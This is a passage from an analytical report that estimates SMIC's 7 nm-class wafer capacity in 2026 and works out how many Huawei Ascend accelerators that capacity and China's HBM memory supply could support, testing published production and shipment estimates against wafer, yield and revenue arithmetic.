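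Scanners can also sit idle for lack of other machines. Zhao said in early 2026 that SMIC had bought some key equipment before the supporting equipment was available, so some of it might not be part of a working line that year. An estimate based on purchases would include those idle scanners, and it might also place machines in the wrong fab, since SMIC obtained some of its equipment through other Chinese firms.

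It is also unclear what UBS means by "advanced". The bank put the word in quotation marks, and Tom's Hardware interprets its figures as covering everything from 28 nm down, in which case SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity would be considerably smaller. The note also gives a "capacity expansion" of 50,000–60,000 wafers in 2026, from 30,000–50,000 in 2025, which could mean total capacity or the amount added each year. The bank's target for the end of 2027 fits yearly additions better, because total capacity would otherwise have to almost triple in 2027. But Zhao expected SMIC to add only about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes. If UBS meant additions of 7 nm-class capacity alone, other Chinese companies would have to supply at least 10,000–20,000 of those wafers, even if all of SMIC's additions were 7 nm-class.

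Three of the figures are close to 50,000 for the end of 2025, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one was SMIC's own target and the other two may be based on the same plans. Nikkei Asia's figure differs from the rest. It describes output, while the others describe capacity, and output lags capacity when machines are new.

SMIC's utilisation, which is its wafer output divided by its estimated capacity, gives a rough test of that explanation. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 93.1%, which left capacity for about 33,000 12-inch wafers a month unused across the whole company. If all of that unused capacity was on the advanced lines, SMIC could have had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month and produced only 12,000, so both estimates could have been right in February.

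The explanation works less well for the third quarter, when utilisation had risen to 97.3% and only about 13,400 wafers a month of capacity were unused. Patel and colleagues' forecast implies about 56,000 wspm of advanced capacity by the end of September, if capacity grew evenly over the year. SMIC would then have had to produce at least 43,000 advanced wafers a month. This inference is weakened by the shipment figures, which equalled only about 91% of three months' capacity, and SMIC doesn't explain why that is below its stated utilisation. Even so, a large idle advanced line is hard to reconcile with the third-quarter figures unless SMIC leaves machines out of its stated capacity until they are ready for production.

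Output is also unlikely to have caught up so quickly from Nikkei Asia's figure. SMIC's total monthly capacity grew by about 17,000 12-inch wafers between the first and third quarters. If advanced capacity was no more than 20,000 wafers a month in February, it would have reached 37,000 at most, even if all the added capacity was advanced. The forecast of 60,000 by the end of 2026 requires a higher starting point.

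### The revenue test

If SMIC sells tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, they should make up a large part of its revenue. SMIC doesn't publish a price for them, so checking this requires a range of assumed prices. Across all products, 凤凰网 calculates average revenue of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. Multiplying by shipments gives wafer revenue of about $3.06 billion for the quarter. 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of that, or $2.41 billion.

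| Advanced wafers sold per month | Share of wafer revenue at $5,000 each | At $10,000 | At $15,000 | Price at which they would account for all 12-inch revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 20% | 29% | $40,000 |
| 35,000 | 17% | 34% | 52% | $23,000 |
| 50,000 | 25% | 49% | 74% | $16,000 |

The 40–50% premium over TSMC in the older Financial Times report supports the higher prices. If TSMC charges about $10,000 for a 7 nm-class wafer, which is another assumption, SMIC would charge $14,000–15,000. Sales of 50,000 wafers a month at $15,000 would leave only about $160 million a quarter in revenue for all of SMIC's other 12-inch wafers, of which it sells at least several hundred thousand. That can't be right, so either SMIC sells far fewer than 50,000 advanced wafers a month or it charges much less than the reported premium suggests.

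At $10,000 the answer is less clear. If SMIC sold 50,000 a month, everything else would average $1,300 per 12-inch equivalent, compared with about $1,900 if it sold 20,000. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company has been raising its prices, so the lower average seems doubtful, but it isn't impossible.

The revenue categories allow a stricter test if SMIC counts phone processors under smartphones and accelerators under computers and tablets. Those two categories brought in about $437 million and $560 million in the third quarter, including revenue from many mature chips. Even if all $997 million came from advanced wafers, their average price could be at most $6,600 with sales of 50,000 wafers a month, $9,500 with 35,000 and $16,600 with 20,000. But SMIC may well count accelerators elsewhere. Consumer electronics is its largest category,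 at 40.6% of wafer revenue, and its contents aren't clear from the filings.

SMIC could be producing many advanced wafers despite its low revenue if it earns little per wafer. Huawei might get a discount as SMIC's most important advanced customer, or the state might cover part of the cost outside the wafer price. SMIC might also charge for working dies rather than whole wafers, in which case poor yields would reduce its revenue per wafer.

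The evidence supports a range of 20,000 to 60,000 wspm for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity in late 2026, with about 35,000 as a middle figure. The lower end assumes that Nikkei Asia's sources were right and that little has changed since February. The upper end is Patel and colleagues' forecast. The middle figure is a judgement. It is close to the most that SMIC could have reached from Nikkei Asia's starting point, and it fits the revenue data at wafer prices of around $10,000. These capacity figures are separate from the low, central and high yield cases.

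### Phones, servers and other AI chips

Huawei can't use all of this capacity for accelerators, and phone processors are probably the largest competing use. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought only a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies, because phone processors made more business sense.

A wafer holds about 449 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, and 370 work at the central defect density. If Huawei needs 40 million such processors a year, SMIC has to finish about 108,000 wafers a year, or 9,000 a month. At a 70% die yield, SMIC would have to finish 10,600 a month. Every additional 10 million processors a year would take about 2,250 more wafers a month at the central yield.

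This estimate can be checked against SMIC's smartphone revenue. At $10,000 a wafer, Huawei's processors would account for about $270 million of the $437 million SMIC earned from phone chips in the third quarter. At $15,000, they would account for 93% of it, leaving little for the power, camera and display chips that also go into phones. So either Huawei needs fewer processors than assumed or the price is closer to $10,000.

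Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could cut phone production to make room for accelerators. SMIC doesn't need to supply other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, because they can still have their processors made at TSMC. Halving Huawei's phone production would free about 4,500 wafers a month. That would be a large gain for the Ascend line if SMIC's capacity is only 20,000 wafers a month, but Huawei would give up much of a profitable phone business.

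Server processors need much less capacity. If Huawei installs one Kunpeng processor for every four of the 1.5 million accelerators expected in 2026, it needs 375,000 processors, or about 800 wafers a month at the 38 working processors per wafer calculated earlier. They may take none of SMIC's capacity, since Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had its server processors and the main switches for its Ascend systems made at TSMC through shell companies. Processors for ordinary servers would add to the total.

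Other AI chip designers compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced-node capacity. Central and local governments help decide which designers get it, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. The sources said Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and smaller developers such as Moore Threads and MetaX, but they did not say how many wafers each receives. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura, told Nikkei Asia that many designers were starting trial production at SMIC because they could no longer rely on foreign foundries.

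The division of memory is a rough guide to how logic wafers might be divided, so the next table uses a 75% share for Huawei, the same as Epoch AI assumes for CXMT's HBM. The table also includes 9,000 wafers a month for phones and 1,000 for server processors.

| SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity (wspm) | Left for all AI accelerators | Huawei's share at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 35,000 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
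| 60,000 | 50,000 | 38,000 |

Capacity for accelerators varies more than total capacity, because phones and servers take a fixed number of wafers. Tripling the total from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers gives Huawei five times as many for Ascends. The middle row is close to the baseline scenario of Patel and colleagues, a forecast in which SMIC could allocate at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend dies.

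Huawei's share may shrink as other designers move their orders to SMIC, and competition for wafers is unlikely to ease soon. Zhao says most of the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. He thinks chips for computing may remain scarce even after that.

### Other Chinese producers

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is the most likely to add 7 nm-class wafers soon. Nikkei Asia reports that central and local governments pressed it to join the effort and that Huawei has given it some technical support. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives an expected output of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would add perhaps a tenth to the middle estimate for SMIC. Because wafers take five to seven months to become finished accelerators, those that Hua Hong starts in December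 2026 won't be ready until May 2027 at the earliest. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's coverage of SMIC's results still described SMIC as the country's only 7 nm-class foundry.

Fabs linked to Huawei are harder to assess. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports suggesting that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. In February, Nikkei Asia described much smaller operations. PengXinWei was a research base with pilot production lines, Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm, and JHICC was testing Chinese-made equipment and materials on a working line. Nothing in Nikkei's account suggests a large supply of Ascend dies in 2026, although equipment spending on the scale Patel and colleagues estimate could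 produce one later.

### How realistic the expansion targets are

To get from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000, China would have to add more than 80,000, as much as SMIC would add in two years at the pace it expected for 2026, including mature processes. To reach the target by early 2028, SMIC would have to put almost all its new capacity into advanced lines, or Hua Hong and Huawei's partners would have to grow very quickly. If SMIC already had 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, the target is much less ambitious, and SMIC alone would come close to it by meeting the forecast of 80,000 in 2027. Export controls on scanners and other equipment are the main limit on how fast any of these companies can expand.

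The capacity of TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, will reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). China also aims to add another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. That is slightly more than SMIC's entire present capacity in 12-inch equivalents, and more than one and a half times the roughly 320,000 wafers a month that TSMC made on its 3 nm and 5 nm families in 2025. If SMIC added 40,000 wafers a month of capacity each year, it would need more than twelve years to add that much.

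## Checking published production estimates against the arithmetic

A wafer holds about 80 dies of the kind in the Ascend 910B and 910C, so 20,000 wafers a month can't give more than 1.6 million of them, even if every die works. Yet Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wspm to make "millions of Ascend die per month". Taken literally, that is impossible. The number of good dies from 20,000 wspm is:

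| Period | Low case | Central case | High case | Every die good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 320,000 | 640,000 | 960,000 | 1.6 million |
| Quarter | 960,000 | 1.9 million | 2.9 million | 4.8 million |
| Year | 3.8 million | 7.7 million | 11.5 million | 19.2 million |

SMIC could easily reach "millions" in a year, but could do so in a quarter only if yields reach about the central case. Other statements in the same article suggest that the figure is annual. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. In the central case, making a million dies a year takes 2,600 wspm, or 6% of the 45,000 wspm they forecast for the end of 2025, while making a million a quarter takes 23%. They also expected tens of millions of dies a year if SMIC made only Ascends, and the central case gives 17 million at 45,000 wspm.

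"Per month" is therefore probably a slip for "per year". Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, which draws on the same research, gives several million chips a year for the same 20,000 wspm. The annual figure is plausible even if "chips" means finished accelerators, since 240,000 wafers a year would make about 2.9 million working 910Cs in the central case.

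### Five million dies in a quarter

Tom's Hardware also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei would get over 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half its output to Ascends, even at a yield below 50%. Half of the forecast 60,000 wspm is 30,000 wspm, or 90,000 wafers a quarter. Those wafers hold 7.2 million dies. At a yield below 50%, fewer than 3.6 million would work, and the central case gives 2.9 million.

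To reach 5 million, at least one of the assumptions has to change. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | As stated | Needed for 5 million good dies |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | Under 50% | 69% |
| Share of SMIC's capacity | 50% | 69% |
| SMIC's capacity | 60,000 wspm | 83,000 wspm |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 111 (a die of about 500 mm²) |
| Production period | 3 months | 4.2 months |

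The required yield and die size contradict the claim. Ascends could take a larger share of capacity, but that would leave less for phone processors. The required capacity exceeds even the 80,000 wspm that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, although it might be within reach if the estimate included Huawei's own fabs. The claim is harder still to defend because dies finished in the fourth quarter come from wafers started around the middle of the year, when capacity on the same forecast was closer to 52,000 wspm. That lowers the ceiling from 3.6 million to about 3.1 million.

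A mix-up of units is another possibility. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in all of 2026 if it had memory for every available die. In the central case, 5 million 910Cs would take 417,000 wafers, about two-thirds of the wafers they forecast SMIC would start that year. By this arithmetic, SMIC could supply enough dies for 5 million accelerators in a year, but not 5 million dies in a quarter on half the capacity.

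A claim in Wccftech's account of the CSIS report matches the arithmetic better. It says that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would produce 400,000 910Cs a month. The wafer formula gives the same number before packaging, or 300,000 after a quarter of the packages fail. But the calculation assigns all of SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers to the 910C.

### The stock of TSMC dies

Ascend shipments up to the end of 2025 are weak evidence of SMIC's output because Huawei had so many dies from TSMC, which it ordered through shell companies. Without those dies, shipments should be a better test than forecasts. Patel and colleagues put the number of TSMC dies at 2.9 million, and CSIS's government sources put it at more than 2 million. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies inside a 910C. To make 2.9 million good dies itself, SMIC would need about 91,000 wafers in the central case.

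Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 units contain 1.46 million dies. The 2024 units contain between 0.51 million dies (if all were 910Bs) and 0.76 million (if only half were). At a packaging yield of 75%, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies over the two years.

The TSMC stock could have supplied almost all of that. If CSIS's figure of 2 million is closer to the truth, SMIC had to supply between 0.6 and 1.0 million dies, which takes only 800 to 1,300 wspm over two years in the central case. Shipments don't set an upper limit on SMIC's output either, because dies without memory go into storage.

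Direct estimates of SMIC's production in 2025 differ by a factor of about four. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies, which would take 6,500 wspm in the central case. J.P. Morgan, as reported by Tom's Hardware, expected Chinese fabs to make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei, counted as if each measured 700 mm², which would take about 1,800 wspm.

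In the higher estimate, Patel and colleagues put the total number of Ascends with enough memory at 1.175 million, which is lower than the 1.5 million they credit to SMIC alone. Packaging losses of about a fifth would explain the difference, but only if none of the TSMC dies counted towards the total.

### What the 2025 shipment figures count

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
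| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced, whatever the origin of the dies |
| IDC | 812,000 | Accelerators shipped in China |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Forecast shipments of the 910 series |
| Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 910Cs, and at most 1 million dies | Planned output, including inventory |
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | "Production capacity" |

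The IDC figure comes from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and the Mizuho figure comes from TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg's report on the 910C appears in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, and the die count for 2025 is from Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*.

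The figure of 200,000 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who gave it to the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia on 12 June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes his testimony, in which he projected that Huawei would deliver most or all of these chips within China. The figure seems to cover Huawei's total output. If so, it was about four times too low, and Patel and colleagues rejected it at the time.

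The 200,000 figure is plausible if it counts only 910Cs made entirely from Chinese compute dies. Making that many at a 75% packaging yield takes 533,000 good dies, or about 1,400 wspm in the central case. J.P. Morgan's 600,000 to 650,000 dies would be enough for 225,000 to 244,000 at the same yield. The testimony and the shipment figures could both be right if Kessler left out the TSMC dies, but the quoted remarks don't make clear whether that happened.

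Estimates with the same number of accelerators can imply different numbers of dies, so a shipment total can't determine the number of wafers without a breakdown by model. Patel and colleagues' mix for 2025 contains 1.46 million dies, almost 50% more than the maximum from Bloomberg's sources. With no packaging losses, one million dies would make 300,000 910Cs and 400,000 910Bs, which adds up to Mizuho's 700,000. To reach IDC's 812,000 with a million dies, Huawei could have made no more than 188,000 910Cs.

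### Working back from 1.5 million Ascends in 2026

Epoch AI does give a breakdown for 2026. The next table divides each type by the number of working accelerators per wafer.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Wafers, central case | Wafers, high to low case | Central case per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 24,200 | 16,000–37,500 | 2,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 10,300 | 6,800–16,000 | 900 |
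| Both 950s | 1.07 million | 34,500 | 22,800–53,500 | 2,900 |
| 910C, if SMIC makes every die | 430,000 | 35,800 | 19,500–71,700 | 3,000 |

With a line yield of 95%, the 950s need about 3,000 wafer starts a month. If N+3 has 50% more defects than in the central case, they need about 4,100.

The 910C row could be close to zero. If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025, Huawei began 2026 with at least 2.4 million left over from the two foundries, more than the 1.15 million needed for the year's 910Cs. With J.P. Morgan's lower figure, the leftover stock would be 0.6 to 0.9 million dies, and SMIC would still have to make more.

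Epoch AI built its estimate from memory supply, so the wafer count is a separate check on it. The estimate requires 2,900 wspm, which fits within SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity. But this is a weak test, because 2,900 wspm is under a tenth of the middle estimate of that capacity and would fit within almost any published figure. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. That report adds only limited support, because half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship, so both totals partly reflect the company's own targets.

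Earlier forecasts for 2026 were much lower than Epoch AI's. Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1.6 million dies, including inventory, whereas the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate contain 3 million. J.P. Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² from Chinese fabs. In Epoch AI's estimate, the 950s alone need 2.85 million dies of 400 mm², which have about the same total area as 1.6 million of J.P. Morgan's. The 950PR explains much of the difference, because it doesn't draw on the scarce supply of HBM.

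A yearly average also understates the wafers needed in peak months. According to RTHK (2026), Huawei sent 950PR samples to customers in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. If every 950 shipped in those six months, SMIC would have had to finish about 5,800 wafers a month for them in the central case. With the five- to seven-month lag used earlier, production would have started between December 2025 and February 2026. J.P. Morgan estimates a longer lag for the 910C, with six months in the fab and two in packaging, which would move the start to November 2025.

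### Shipments in 2026 so far

IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is the best available test of these forecasts. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). That is almost twice the 300,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues forecast for the whole year. Their forecast was too low because they assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and that slower memory was no substitute, not because their wafer arithmetic was wrong.

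Reaching 1.5 million would require another 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. Huawei managed a similar increase in 2025, when at least 37% of its shipments came in the first half. The same seasonal pattern would give at most 1.55 million for 2026, so Epoch AI's estimate is achievable but close to that maximum.

The mix of chips is harder to reconcile. Even if Huawei shipped all of the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates by June, it must have shipped another 142,000 accelerators. If these were 950PRs, they would need only about 4,600 wafers, but SMIC would have had to start those wafers by January. RTHK's sources said in March that mass production would begin in April. If they meant wafer starts, none of those wafers could have become accelerators by June. However, Epoch AI puts the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter, and the sources may have meant packaging.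 The extra units could also be 910Bs, additional 910Cs or chips finished in 2025. Either of the first two would mean that Huawei had more foreign HBM than Epoch AI estimates.

Two industry forecasts are compatible with Huawei shipping about 1.5 million chips over the full year, but neither is a strong check. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites TrendForce's forecast that 5 million high-end AI chips will ship in China in 2026. If Huawei kept the 28% share that IDC estimated for the first half, it would ship 1.4 million. But TrendForce's growth rate of 83% implies only 2.7 million chips in 2025, compared with IDC's 4 million, so the two firms must be counting different products. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators from Chinese vendors, with Huawei taking more than half. Huawei would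 exceed the implied minimum of 1.06 million even if its shipments fell slightly in the second half.

Shipments in the second half should reveal more about SMIC, because most of them should be 950s, which can't use the TSMC dies. If all 928,000 are 950s, they would take about 30,000 finished wafers in the central case, or 5,000 a month for six months. The low case would take 7,700 a month. Meeting Epoch AI's estimate would show that SMIC can supply wafers for large dies at roughly that rate, but a shortfall would be harder to interpret because memory or packaging could also cause it.

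## Wafer starts required for each target, compared with SMIC's capacity

In the central case, a cluster of 1 million H100e (target B) takes about 5,400 wafers of Ascend 950 dies a month for a year, or 9–27% of SMIC's estimated 7 nm-class capacity. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output (target C) takes about 124,000 wafers a month, twice the highest estimate of that capacity. Memory is a tighter limit than wafers for both targets if every chip uses HBM.

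### Wafers for each target

Target B requires 2 million working 950s, at 0.5 H100e each. Since 75% of packages work, the packaging plants must assemble 2.67 million, which takes 5.33 million good dies. A wafer yields 82 good dies out of 143, so SMIC must finish about 65,000 wafers. The tables use a rounded 31 working accelerators per wafer, which gives 64,500.

The table shows the wafers needed for each target, with the monthly average over a year in brackets.

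| Target and chip | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 910C | 20,800 (1,700) | 10,400 (870) | 5,700 (470) |
| A, 950 | 10,000 (830) | 6,500 (540) | 4,300 (350) |
| B, 910C | 208,000 (17,400) | 104,000 (8,700) | 56,800 (4,700) |
| B, 950 | 100,000 (8,300) | 64,500 (5,400) | 42,600 (3,500) |
| C, 910C | 4.8 million (399,000) | 2.4 million (200,000) | 1.3 million (109,000) |
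| C, 950 | 2.3 million (192,000) | 1.5 million (124,000) | 980,000 (82,000) |

These totals leave out spare chips, wafers lost during fabrication, and host processors and switches. For target B on the 950, a 5% allowance for spare chips raises the count from 64,500 wafers to 67,700, and a line yield of 95% raises it to 71,300 wafer starts. Host processors and switches add another 25% if SMIC makes them on the same lines, for a total of 89,100, or 7,400 a month. The three corrections add 38% altogether, mostly because of the host processors and switches.

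The next table uses the same corrections for every target, except that target C needs no spares and supporting chips add only about 10% for the 910C.

| Wafer starts per month, with corrections | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 910C | 2,100 | 1,100 | 580 |
| A, 950 | 1,200 | 740 | 490 |
| B, 910C | 21,100 | 10,600 | 5,800 |
| B, 950 | 11,500 | 7,400 | 4,900 |
| C, 910C | 462,000 | 231,000 | 126,000 |
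| C, 950 | 252,000 | 163,000 | 107,000 |

The 950 rows assume that N+3 has no more defects than N+2. If N+3 had 50% more defects, target B would require about 10,000 wafer starts a month in the central case, close to the figure for the 910C.

### How the totals compare with SMIC's capacity

SMIC can probably start between 20,000 and 60,000 7 nm-class wafers a month in late 2026, with a middle estimate of 35,000. Chips for phones and servers, along with other designers' AI chips, use part of that capacity. This leaves Huawei about 7,500 wafers a month for Ascends in the low case, 19,000 in the middle case and 38,000 in the high case. The table compares these capacities with the corrected wafer starts for the Ascend 950 in the central case.

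| Capacity (wspm) | Target A uses | Target B uses | Target C uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SMIC: 20,000 | 4% | 37% | 8.1 times the capacity |
| All of SMIC: 35,000 | 2% | 21% | 4.6 times |
| All of SMIC: 60,000 | 1% | 12% | 2.7 times |
| Huawei's share: 7,500 | 10% | 99% | 22 times |
| Huawei's share: 19,000 | 4% | 39% | 8.6 times |
| Huawei's share: 38,000 | 2% | 20% | 4.3 times |

The last three rows count some server processors twice, because Huawei's share already excludes 1,000 wspm for them. The error is small except in the row for 7,500.

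Target A is easily achievable under any of these estimates. Even with 910Cs in the low case, it would need 2,100 wafer starts per month, just over a quarter of the lowest estimate of Huawei's share.

Huawei could meet Target B in most cases. With 19,000 wspm, it could supply the cluster from 950s in all three yield cases, and from 910Cs in all but the low case. With 7,500, it could barely supply the cluster in the central case and would have nothing left for other customers. If Huawei ordered all the wafers today and wanted the finished chips in a year, the five- to seven-month production lag would raise the requirement from 7,400 wspm to between 12,700 and 17,800. That is still within 19,000, but it would displace most of Huawei's other Ascend production.

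Target C is out of reach because it requires more wafer starts than SMIC's highest estimated capacity in every yield case, even before the corrections. Even if every die and package worked, it would take about 54,000 wspm, which is more than the middle estimate of SMIC's total 7 nm capacity.

China's reported aim of 100,000 advanced wafers a month would bring target C closer. Allowing for line losses and supporting chips, reaching the target with that many wafers would require a die yield of 94% for the Ascend 950, or 78% if packaging yield rose to 90%. Without those allowances, the formula gives 71% and 60%, and the 60% is only slightly above the central case. A 94% yield on a 400 mm² die implies about 0.015 defects per square centimetre, a quarter of the density assumed for TSMC's H100 wafers. Even 78% is better than the high case. All 100,000 wafers would also have to go to Ascends and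 their supporting chips, leaving none for phones or other designers.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow to nearly 100 million H100e a year by 2028. At the 950's 15.5 H100e per wafer, matching that would take almost 540,000 wspm, which is more than SMIC's entire present capacity across all processes. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025, McGuire calculated from chip counts that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. In McGuire's most generous scenario, 4 million Ascend 950s provide about 2% of Nvidia's 2027 output, so matching half of that output would take roughly 100 million chips, or 270,000 finished wafers a month in the central case.

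### Which assumptions matter most

The ranking depends on how far each assumption could plausibly move. The baseline is 19,000 wafer starts per month for Ascend chips, with central-case yields. A year of starts at that rate would supply 2.6 clusters the size of target B, if memory supply were not a constraint. The table changes one assumption at a time from this baseline.

| Assumption changed | Range | Target B clusters per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
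|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity | 20,000–60,000 wspm | 1.0–5.1 | 5.1 |
| Ascends' share of 35,000 wspm | 20–100% | 0.9–4.7 | 5.0 |
| Die yield | 38–74% | 1.7–3.2 | 2.0 |
| Extra wafers for supporting chips | 75–0% | 1.8–3.2 | 1.8 |
| Compute per accelerator | 0.41–0.52 H100e | 2.1–2.7 | 1.3 |
| Packaging yield | 75–95% | 2.6–3.2 | 1.3 |
| Line yield | 90–98% | 2.4–2.6 | 1.1 |

Capacity and allocation each affect output more than all the yields combined. Going from the worst to the best values for die, packaging and line yield together changes output by a factor of about 2.7, roughly half the effect of either of the first two rows. To estimate how many Ascends China can make, a reliable figure for Huawei's wafer allocation would be more useful than better yield data, although press coverage of SMIC concentrates on yield.

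The bottom of the allocation range, 20%, is 7,000 wspm, which is what the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce for AI chips in 2025. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected at most 18,000 by 2027, mainly for Ascends. The baseline of 19,000 for 2026 is already higher than that. However, the bank also expected the yield on the 910B's die to rise from 30% to 70% by 2027, which is above the yield in the high case. At that yield and 78 dies per wafer, 18,000 wspm would give about 4.4 million working 910Cs a year after packaging losses, or 3.5 million H100e, which is 15% of target C.

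The compute row covers only the versions of the 950 now on sale. A future design that did as much arithmetic per transistor as the H100 would raise the baseline from 2.6 clusters to 4.1 with no extra wafers, a larger gain than the die yield assumed in the high case would bring.

Die yield has the largest effect on the number of wafers that one fixed cluster needs, and capacity and allocation have none. Target B needs 55% more wafers at the low die yield than at the central one, and about 20% fewer at the high one.

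### Whether memory or wafers set the limit

Memory would limit the output of a cluster made entirely of 950DTs, the version with HBM. At a 25% HBM yield, each DRAM wafer supports 3.1 working 950DTs, so target B needs about 645,000 DRAM wafers. That is seven times Huawei's estimated supply of Chinese HBM wafers for 2026 and twice the estimate for 2027. Target C would take 1.2 million DRAM wafers a month, whereas Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 300,000 a month across all its memory products by the end of 2025.

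Published accounts disagree about whether SMIC's capacity is the main bottleneck. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascends by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI names HBM as the bottleneck. Nikkei Asia, however, describes insufficient advanced chip capacity as a key bottleneck for China. Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design but do not compare it with memory. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and steering it towards Huawei.

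Other reports name several limits. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), published by a think tank in Bratislava, singles out lithography equipment and memory. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained. These descriptions can be accurate even if only one of these limits is holding back output at a given time.

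Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different companies. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI model Huawei, which gets the most wafers. Nikkei Asia and Liang and Li cover the whole industry, including the designers that have to share what Huawei leaves. If Huawei has a 75% share, the others get about 2,500 wspm if SMIC's capacity is 20,000, or 6,000 if it is 35,000. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon, one of these designers, aims to make half a million AI chips that year. If each chip contains one or two dies the size of the 910C's, that would take between 1,800 and 3,700 wspm in the central case, so Cambricon alone could use up the 2,500 wspm. Giving Huawei priority can therefore leave other designers short of wafers while Huawei is short of memory.

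The number of wafer starts Huawei could use each month depends on how many chips it makes without HBM. The next table estimates this number from the memory Huawei is likely to have. It assumes that Huawei makes 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026 and doubles that each year, which is a guess. The 2026 ranges depend on whether SMIC has to make the dies for that year's 910Cs. The ranges for later years correspond to HBM yields of 25% and 50%. All the estimates assume a 95% line yield and exclude supporting chips.

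| Accelerators finished in | HBM chips only, central case | With 950PRs, central case | With 950PRs, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 900–4,000 | 3,000–6,200 | 4,700–11,000 |
| 2027 | 2,700–5,400 | 7,000–9,600 | 10,800–14,900 |
| 2028 | 4,700–9,500 | 13,200–18,000 | 20,500–27,800 |

If Huawei made only chips that use HBM, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI would be right that memory is the limit. Memory would limit production in 2026 and 2027 even if Huawei's share of SMIC's capacity were only 7,500 wafer starts per month. SMIC's capacity would become the limit in 2028 only if that share did not grow and CXMT's yield reached about 50%.

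The 950PR lets Huawei use wafers that would otherwise have no memory, so SMIC could limit Huawei in 2026 if capacity were near 20,000 wspm, yields were near the low case, and few TSMC dies were left for the 910C. By 2027, a Huawei share of 7,500 wspm would be too small in the low case and, with better HBM yields, in the central case too. By 2028, even 19,000 wspm would be too small at low yields. A shortage at SMIC is therefore possible now and becomes more likely as memory supply improves, unless SMIC also expands. If SMIC reaches the 80,000 wspm that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, Huawei's share would be about 52,500 wspm and memory would remain the limit for HBM chips through 2028.

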